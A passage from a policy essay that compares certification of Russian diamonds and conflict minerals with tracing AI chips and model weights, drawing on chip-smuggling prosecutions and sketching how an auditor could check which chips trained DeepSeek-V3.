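The G7 countries needed proof of origin once they decided to ban Russian diamonds, which the European Commission's *Restrictions on Diamonds* (2025) estimates earned Russia €4 billion a year. Kimberley certificates were of limited use because Russia is a member and issues valid ones. In the EU, the ban came into force in stages while the date for compulsory tracing kept moving:

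| Date | What took effect in the EU | Plan for compulsory tracing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | Ban on diamonds directly from Russia | Due in September |
| 1 March 2024 | Ban on Russian stones of 1 carat or more cut in other countries | Due in September |
| 1 September 2024 | Threshold lowered to 0.5 carats | Postponed to March 2025 |
| 1 March 2025 | Certificates for rough diamonds must list every country of mining | Postponed to January 2026 |
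| 1 January 2026 | Importers of polished diamonds must sign a statement of origin | Replaced by the statement |

The original plan, as JCK (2024) describes it, was to certify every imported stone above half a carat through a blockchain-based tracking system. Rough diamonds would first go to the Diamond Office in Antwerp, where officials would inspect them and issue a 35-digit number. According to the Antwerp World Diamond Centre (AWDC), that number was supposed to stay with the goods, so an importer could later show that a polished diamond came from inspected rough.

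Checking rough diamonds works in the EU because Belgium handles 99.99% of the bloc's rough imports, so one office can check nearly all of them. Tracing the stones becomes harder when they leave for cutting, which happens in India for more than 90% of the world's diamonds, according to IPIS's *A tale of two diamond certification schemes*. Cutting changes a stone's shape and weight, and one rough stone may become two polished ones. Factories would have to keep each number matched to the right stone throughout. Their customers' countries had also not agreed on what proof they wanted.

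The United States was reluctant from early on. The Gazette's *US Softens Stance On G7 Diamond Certification* reports that a US official told Reuters any system had to satisfy African producers, India, the Emirates and American companies, and that Washington could not promise one by September 2024. Botswana objected to the cost and disruption. The G7 responded by planning a second checking office there, which the UK government's *Joint statement on G7 diamond sanctions* said should open as soon as possible in 2025. The Commission's December 2025 guidance still named only the Antwerp office for checking EU imports.

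By then the Commission had acknowledged "a lack of coherence" in what different countries accepted as evidence. In April 2026 the EU changed its law to require due-diligence statements "instead of certificates" for polished diamonds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The importer must declare that, to the best of its knowledge, the stones are not Russian, keep the statement for five years, and produce supporting papers on request. AWDC's *EU Import Guidelines* (2025) call this an "effort obligation" rather than a "result obligation", and say that using a tracing system is optional. The EU's approach is now close to conflict-minerals reporting, which requires companies to try to find the origin but not to succeed.

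The ban also leaves lawful routes for Russian stones. The half-carat threshold applies to a diamond's weight when it enters the EU, and cutting often removes about half the weight. A Russian stone of 0.9 carats is barred as rough, but if a factory in India cuts it to 0.45 carats, an importer can bring it in. Stones that left Russia before the relevant ban are also exempt. IDEX Online's *US Extends Russian Diamond Import Waiver to 2027* reports that the United States renewed a similar exemption in August 2026 for another year. Anyone checking such a stone needs to know when it left Russia as well as where it came from.

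The change for rough diamonds was more useful. Since March 2025, dealers can no longer bring newly mined stones of half a carat or more into the EU on a certificate marked only "mixed origin". The certificate must name the countries of origin. That list still depends on the honesty of whoever supplied it, but it is specific enough for investigators to check against invoices and shipping records.

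RBC's *Минфин заявил о провале инициативы G7 по сертификации алмазов* (2026) reports that Russia's finance ministry regards the whole G7 effort as a failure. Kommersant's *Минфин ожидает подорожания бриллиантов в странах G7* (2026) reports that the deputy minister, Alexei Moiseev, said he could not imagine how anyone could check every diamond. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and the import ban remains in force, but he is largely right so far about tracing individual stones.

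### What a laboratory can tell

A good laboratory test would make much of this paperwork unnecessary, but diamonds are harder to test than coltan. A diamond is almost pure carbon, with traces of other elements and perhaps a few tiny mineral grains. These impurities vary within a mine and overlap between mines. No laboratory appears able to reliably identify the country of origin of a single polished diamond of unknown history. The laboratory grading reports that EU importers may submit as supporting evidence normally describe a stone's weight, colour, clarity and cut, which don't establish where it was mined.

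Experts can do better with a large parcel of rough straight from a mine, because each mine has a typical "footprint", or mix of stones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the stones from mine A are brown and 5% of those from mine B. One brown stone is only weak evidence for mine A. In a parcel of 200, however, an expert would expect about 20 brown stones from A and 10 from B. The number from B would typically vary by about

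√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3,

so a parcel with 20 brown stones would be very unusual for mine B. Real experts compare several features at once. But the method fails after mixing. A parcel with 100 stones from each mine would have about 15 brown ones and match neither footprint well, and a dealer who sorts by colour destroys the pattern entirely.

The alternative is to record a stone before it enters the trade and recognise it later. A laboratory that has scanned a rough diamond can check whether a polished one could have been cut from it. The diamond company De Beers has tried a simpler record in Sierra Leone through GemFair, a programme for small-scale miners. Miners with the full kit photograph each diamond against a ruler, weigh it, enter the details on a tablet and seal the stone in a bag with a code. When researchers visited in 2019 and 2020, only a few miners had tablets. GemFair could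 show that its exports came from participating mines, but it didn't trace each stone to a particular mine, and it stopped tracking the stones when they entered De Beers's normal sales channels.

### The dispute over the definition

The Kimberley Process's members met in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and again failed to agree on a wider definition of conflict diamonds. At the opening, Ronnie VanderLinden, who leads the World Diamond Council, had asked them for "a decision on two words". IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition* reports that he will ask Ghana, the next chair, to take up the question. The civil society coalition said members also could not agree on whether to acknowledge concerns that diamonds were financing Russia's war.

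Earlier attempts to change the definition had failed in 2019, 2022 and 2025. IDEX Online's *WDC Chief* explains that in 2025 Western countries wanted it to include armed forces that work for a state. Many African producers thought this would politicise the scheme and undermine their sovereignty. In May they had proposed their own wording, which the World Diamond Council said had broad support. The coalition said afterwards that vetoes had come from all sides, so Russia's objections can't fully explain the failure.

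Bin Sulayem says the slow pace is unavoidable if sovereign states are to take part. Good Governance Africa reports a similar argument from the scheme's supporters, that few producing countries would have joined if the original definition had covered governments. This is probably true. Russia would hardly have accepted a rule that could bar its own diamonds, and without the largest producer the ban on trading with non-members would have been much weaker.

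But the need to keep governments in the scheme also affects how well they check one another. IPIS and its co-authors argue that governments play down weak controls because they have a strong interest in defending their own certificates. They describe the members' peer reviews as increasingly infrequent and shallow, with strict confidentiality and little follow-up. Bin Sulayem points to the civil society observers as a check on this, and to recent reforms such as a permanent secretariat and digital certificates. Digital certificates are harder to forge, but they don't prevent a government from issuing a genuine certificate for the wrong stones.

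IPIS and IMPACT would put more of the duty on companies, with independent audits and published results. Bin Sulayem says company checks already work alongside government certificates, which set the legal minimum. That could work if the companies had their own evidence, but many of them currently rely on the certificates.

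## Which of these lessons carry over to chips?

Chips are easier to trace than ore or diamonds, but tracing them gives an investigator less of the evidence needed. After locating 2,048 chips, the investigator still has to find out who used them and for which model.

Nobody appears to have published a detailed comparison of chip controls and mineral schemes. Ansari draws lessons for chip controls from nuclear safeguards, the chemical weapons treaty and banks' checks on their customers, but not from mineral schemes. The parallels drawn here are therefore inferences from two separate records, and several of the chip cases are still allegations.

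| | Tin or tantalum ore | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Lost at the smelter | Fixed at the factory | A hash, which changes if anyone alters a weight |
| Sources | About 2,800 mapped mines in eastern Congo alone | One company makes almost all the advanced ones | Any large enough cluster |
| Copying | Impossible | Very difficult | Free and unlimited |
| How a distant buyer gets the benefit | Lorry and ship | Shipment, or a login from abroad | Download |

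### What makes chips easier to trace

Metal can be melted down and still be used, but a chip such as the H800 must stay intact to train a model, so a smuggled chip keeps its identity for as long as it is useful. Cankaya explains in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* that manufacturers burn a unique number into each chip by blowing tiny fuses. An inspector can read the number through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip. A smuggler could garble the number by blowing more fuses, but changing it to a chosen number would mean taking the chip out of its package and rebuilding the circuit with an ion beam, which is hardly practical for thousands of chips.

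Cankaya infers that TSMC keeps a record of these numbers. He cites no confirmation from the company, but TSMC would find it hard to track manufacturing faults without such a record. Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a hash of the record now, before any government has a strong reason to tamper with it. The hash would not reveal any chip numbers, but it would no longer match the record if an insider later deleted 2,000 chips. It could not show that the record was complete when TSMC hashed it.

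Other electronics are harder to trace. Semiconductor Engineering's *New Rules Put The Squeeze On Semiconductor Gray Market* quotes Daniel DiMase, the founder of Aerocyonics, who says surplus and rejected parts can pass as authentic because chips lack a standard identity. A register covering several makers of AI chips would need a common format for chip identities.

The choke point for chips also comes at a better stage, before any trader has handled them. Ore passes through several traders before it reaches the smelter, so the smelter's auditors depend on those traders' records. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants making reasonably advanced chips in 2023, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes building a secret plant for untraced "ghost chips" anywhere near the state of the art as difficult. A chip register could therefore start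 out accurate and pick up errors with later sales, whereas a sack of coltan may have a false tag from the beginning.

Chips are also harder to hide when they are in use. A smuggler can carry 100,000 carats of diamonds in a suitcase, but a cluster the size of the one DeepSeek declared for V3 needs about 2 megawatts of electricity.

### What makes models harder to trace

Ore has to travel to its buyer, but a developer in Shenzhen can rent chips in Johor and use them remotely. Even a perfect record of where each chip went would therefore not show who used it.

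Weights are harder to trace than chips because they can be copied. At one byte each, V3's 671 billion weights would fit on a portable drive. Global Witness caught false tagging in Congo by comparing the amount of tagged ore with what the mines could have produced. That comparison doesn't work for copies of a model, because making more copies takes no extra training. It does work for computing time. A cluster of 2,048 chips can supply 49,152 chip hours a day, so a developer who attributes more than that to the cluster in a day must have used other chips.

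Several clusters can also contribute to one model. A developer may create the starting weights on one cluster, train them further on a second, and use answers from a model trained on a third as training data. Each stone in a mixed parcel of diamonds comes from a single mine, but later training changes the same weights as earlier training, so an investigator can't attribute each weight to a single cluster.

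Governments have cheated on minerals too, as Rwanda allegedly did by exaggerating its mining output. A government hiding AI training would have more technical options. Ansari warns that a state could compromise a whole production run by inserting a back door during design, manufacture or packaging, rather than altering chips one by one. Chips also emit no radiation for border guards to detect, unlike nuclear material. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that some chips may be in sensitive military facilities, where a government would be reluctant to admit inspectors.

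### Gaps in the definition

The Kimberley Process's definition of conflict diamonds excludes diamonds that fund violence by governments. US chip controls had a similar gap until 19 November 2026, because they restricted shipments of chips but not most rentals. The US government closed that gap by changing its own rule, whereas any one of the Kimberley Process's 60 participants can block a new definition.

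The definition of training may leave the next gap. Ansari describes how a developer could get around rules based on the amount of computing by training a large "teacher" model, never releasing it, and using it to train a smaller model that stays below the limit. The same method would work with provenance claims. A developer could train the teacher on Blackwell chips and the published model on H800s, then truthfully say that the published model was trained on H800s.

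To prevent this, a rule would have to cover the chips behind any model whose answers went into the training data. Such a rule would often matter. DeepSeek, for example, openly used R1 to improve V3. It would also take a lot of work to enforce, because developers use other companies' models as well as their own.

### Genuine labels on dummy servers

Officials in Congo put valid tags on sacks from the wrong mines. In the Super Micro case, American prosecutors describe much the same trick with servers. According to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, the defendants sent real servers to China and set out thousands of non-working replicas in Southeast Asia for inspection. Some of the replicas were in a rented warehouse when the server maker audited it in August 2025.

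Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, two men allegedly removed labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and put them on the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. One of the men, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea makes the scheme hard to doubt, but the charges against the other two defendants remain allegations.

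This failure has therefore already recurred with chips, but it is easier to prevent with chips than with ore. A replica can't sign a random number with a real chip's key, so inspectors who tested the keys instead of reading the stickers would have found the replicas quickly. A more careful smuggler could connect a replica to the real chip in China and relay its signature, but the reply would arrive much too late to have come from a chip in the same room.

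Signed records of training can have the same problem as the mineral tags, because a genuine record of the last day of training doesn't show which chips were used earlier. Nobody appears to have produced an unbroken chain of such records for a frontier model.

### Losing track at a hub

A diamond can lose its documented origin in a trading centre such as Antwerp, where dealers mix stones and obtain new certificates. Chips also go missing at hubs, but they remain identifiable, whereas a dealer could hardly trace an unrecorded polished stone. When a server with banned Nvidia chips turned up in Shanghai, its Taiwanese maker said it had shipped the server to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). An investigator would still need to learn who moved the server from Malaysia to Shanghai.

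*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes records at three stages. Factories would report the chips they make and sell, later holders would report moves and changes of ownership, and cloud companies would identify customers who want large amounts of computing. If the buyer and seller both had to report each sale, a false entry would require both to lie. The OECD doubts that minerals can feasibly be traced through many suppliers, partly because companies blend them along the way. Chips also pass through many hands, but they aren't blended, so that part of the problem doesn't carry over.

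An inspection at the hub proves little about where the chips go afterwards. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that Blackwell chips passed inspection in data centres abroad before someone dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. Nvidia said it had seen no substantiated evidence of such "phantom data centers", according to ICTbusiness' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*. If the report is right, regular location checks would have revealed the move or at least met with a suspicious lack of response.

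### Inspectors with something to sell

ITSCI's income from tagged ore gave it a reason to tag more, and companies that sell chips have a similar reason to approve buyers. Nvidia and Super Micro require their own sales and technical staff to visit the site before they approve an order for more than eight advanced servers, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). Taiwanese prosecutors allege that a company called Flying Tiger got approval for 130 servers that it planned to resell. The data centre where they were supposed to go lacked the electricity and bandwidth for them. If each server held eight chips that drew as much power as a B200, the chips alone would have needed about

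130 × 8 × 1.2 kW ≈ 1,250 kW.

An Nvidia manager allegedly concealed the problem and told the company that the checks were complete. According to the technology news site TNW (2026), prosecutors say he and a Super Micro employee took "unsuspecting" colleagues to the data centre. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that 74 servers reached China and another 56 never left Taiwan.

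The charges include breach of trust, which suggests that prosecutors see the employers as victims. Super Micro also says its cooperation led to the arrest of two of its former employees. The case therefore does little to show that either company wanted the inspection to fail, but it does suggest that sales staff shouldn't inspect their own customers. TNW reported that B300 servers sell in China for around $1 million each, nearly double the American price, which leaves plenty of money for a bribe.

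Regulators could reduce the risk by choosing the auditors themselves and paying them from a common fund. The auditors would also have to check more than the buyer's procedures. Just Security's analysis of mineral schemes proposes making them examine particular purchases as well. For the 130 servers, an auditor could have asked the electricity company how much power the building could draw.

### When a company says it doesn't know

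Most companies that investigated their minerals in 2023 could not tell whether the minerals came from the Congo region. AI developers have less excuse for not knowing which chips they used, even rented ones, because their engineers have to write or choose software that runs on them.

Many developers still don't disclose which hardware trained their models. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, looked for hardware disclosures for the 4,000 most downloaded models on its site in May 2026. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* identifies Zhipu as the only notable developer whose training documents mention Huawei's Ascend chips. Press reports have widely linked DeepSeek to the same chips, but DeepSeek hasn't disclosed using them in its model descriptions or technical reports.

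A disclosure law for AI could bar developers from answering "unable to determine" when asked what type of chip they used themselves. It would have to allow that answer for some other questions, such as who owned a rented chip or what hardware another company used to train an open model that the developer adapted. Companies would probably use this exception often if doing so had no consequences, as they have with conflict minerals. A regulator could require them to name the supplier that refused to answer, and then ask that supplier.

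Even with better records, the company would still have to decide what to do about a problem. A study of 27 digital systems for tracing minerals, published by Germany's development ministry, BMZ, calls traceability "a tool, not a substitute for due diligence".

### Members that nobody can punish

The Kimberley Process has removed or suspended weak members, but it has not acted against Russia, the largest producer. An AI treaty would probably have the same problem with the United States and China. Each would want inspectors to focus on the other, and neither would readily join a body that could punish it. This is a prediction, since no such treaty exists, but Ansari points out that even the International Atomic Energy Agency depends on states' consent and can't enforce its rules alone.

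Other countries can't veto today's chip controls because the United States imposes them itself, but it still needs their help. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* finds that American allies can generally impose some chip controls but often lack legal tools as strong as Washington's. A single government can also loosen its rules quickly, as the Trump administration did when it let Nvidia resume H20 sales three months after stopping them.

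A treaty could separate inspection from punishment. Inspectors would publish their findings without a vote, and each government would then decide whether to keep selling chips to the offender. Experience with minerals supports this division. According to Just Security's analysis, it is unrealistic to expect global standards bodies to shut out a country's minerals, but individual countries can do so through sanctions or import bans.

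### Who bears the cost

The American conflict-minerals law hurt Congolese miners who had nothing to do with armed groups, because foreign buyers found it easier to leave than to investigate. But tracking hardware need not be a large burden on the chip trade. In 2020 the chip company Infineon calculated that adding location tracking to a $2 microcontroller, a small chip that controls a device, would raise its price to $5, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. The same $3 would add less than 0.01% to the price of a $34,000 AI chip. Ansari also cites an estimate that setting up and running the servers for location checks would cost under $1 million over several years.

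Losing access to chips would hurt honest companies much more. By early December 2026, Nvidia had reportedly stopped shipments to Southeast Asia, which looks uncomfortably like the boycott of Congolese tin. Cloud companies headquartered in the US can get an exemption from the new licence requirement for the region, but their local competitors can't.

These restrictions are only weeks old, and nobody seems to have measured their effect on honest local firms. But a Malaysian cloud company could offer better evidence than a Congolese digger could. Regulators could give the company the same exemption if it let them check where its chips are and who its customers are.

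### Auditing one claim about DeepSeek-V3

Suppose DeepSeek claimed that V3 "was trained only on 2,048 H800 chips in one data centre". The word "only" makes this claim stronger than the one DeepSeek made in 2024. Suppose also that DeepSeek cooperated fully with an auditor.

| Part of the claim | Best evidence | Who would hold it | What would disprove it | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
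| The chips are H800s | Each chip's key, matched to a product | Nvidia | A key that Nvidia issued for an H100 | Nvidia's records |
| They were in one data centre | Location checks during training, and electricity bills | Whoever ran the checks, and the electricity company | A signed reply from another site, or too little electricity | The time between checks |
| They ran this job | Records signed during training, and a transcript | DeepSeek | A segment that the auditor can't reproduce within the agreed margin | That nobody tampered with the chips |
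| The job produced V3 | Hashes linking the starting weights to the published file | DeepSeek, though anyone can hash the published file | A hash that doesn't match | How other models contributed to the training data |
| No other chips took part | A full account of the chips DeepSeek owned, rented or borrowed | Nvidia, cloud companies and governments | Proof that one other chip did some of the training | That nobody hid a cluster |

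The auditor would need Nvidia's help from the start, because neither the weights nor a repeated run is likely to distinguish an H800 from an H100. Timing the connections between chips would rule out H800s if the connections were fast, but slow ones could belong to H100s that the owner had deliberately restricted.

Nvidia also has records of its work with DeepSeek. They describe "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware" for developing R1 on the H800, according to a letter from John Moolenaar quoted in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). This is good evidence that DeepSeek tuned its software for H800s, but it doesn't rule out the use of other chips.

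The landlord and the electricity company are useful witnesses because neither has much interest in the outcome. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU hours, so the declared chips would have needed

2,788,000 ÷ (2,048 × 24) ≈ 57 days.

If the landlord's records showed the cluster running for only 40 days, it could have supplied at most 1.97 million hours, and other chips must have supplied the remaining 0.82 million. At 0.7 kilowatts each, the chips would also have used up to

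2,048 × 0.7 kW × 24 × 57 ≈ 2 million kWh.

The chips may have run below full power, but the rest of the servers and the cooling would have added to the total. Half a million would be hard to reconcile with the claim, and 6 million would be a reason to ask what else was running in the building.

Linking the chips to V3 would be harder because no signed records of its 2024 training run appear to exist, and nobody can create them now. The auditor would have to rely on DeepSeek's own checkpoints and logs, and repeat segments of the training.

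The published weights offer some independent evidence. Unemployment Labs matched V3's starting values to Hopper chips. Tong et al. found in *SeedPrints* that the mark left by a model's starting values survives large-scale training and later adaptation, so it can also link a finished model to a particular seed. If DeepSeek disclosed its seed, the auditor could test whether V3 began from it. That test would still not show which chips did the following two months of training.

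The auditor would also have to settle what "only" means. On a broad reading, the claim would be false if R1 had trained on any other chips. On a narrow reading, the auditor would still have to look for chips that DeepSeek had rented through other companies, and the leaked account of Moonshot renting servers from a drone distributor suggests these can be hard to find. With good records, an honest auditor could sign a statement that the evidence fits training on the declared H800s and that nobody had found signs of other chips, but would not say that R1 trained only on the H800s.

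### Who should do the audit?

Nvidia is the best judge of whether a chip is an H800, because it issued the keys and decided which product each chip became. But it sells to the companies it would be auditing, and it often doesn't know who rents its chips.

A national agency can order landlords, electricity companies and cloud companies to hand over records, but it may lack the staff to read them. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security as "extremely constrained". An agency may also keep its evidence secret. According to Arab News, a senior American official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia, but declined to say how the government knew. Outsiders had no way to check the claim at the time. Nine months later,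 Unemployment Labs found Blackwell traces in DeepSeek's V4 models, so the official was probably right about the chips.

Rival governments would be more likely to accept the findings of an international body, if they could agree to create one. Ansari cites a warning that setting one up could take years or decades. The body would also need its own technical staff. IPIS and its co-authors blame the Kimberley Process's weak reviews partly on a lack of independent specialists.

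An independent firm could start much sooner, and a developer might trust it with code and data that it wouldn't show to a competitor or a foreign government. But the firm would have no power to search for undeclared chips, and it might be lenient with a developer that could hire another firm next year.

For a commercial claim like the one about V3, it would probably be best for the firm to examine the training run, Nvidia to identify the chips from their keys, and a national agency to look for undeclared chips. The agency should choose the firm and pay it from a charge on every AI chip sold. At $34 per chip, or 0.1% of the average price Megaspeed paid, sales of 100,000 chips would raise $3.4 million. Unlike ITSCI's levy on tagged ore, this income would not depend on how many claims the auditors approved.

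China is unlikely to accept an auditor chosen by the US Commerce Department, and the US is unlikely to accept one chosen by China. For a claim that matters to both governments, each could appoint its own auditing firm. Both firms would get the same access and publish separate reports. If the reports disagreed, other countries would at least know which chips and dates were in dispute.
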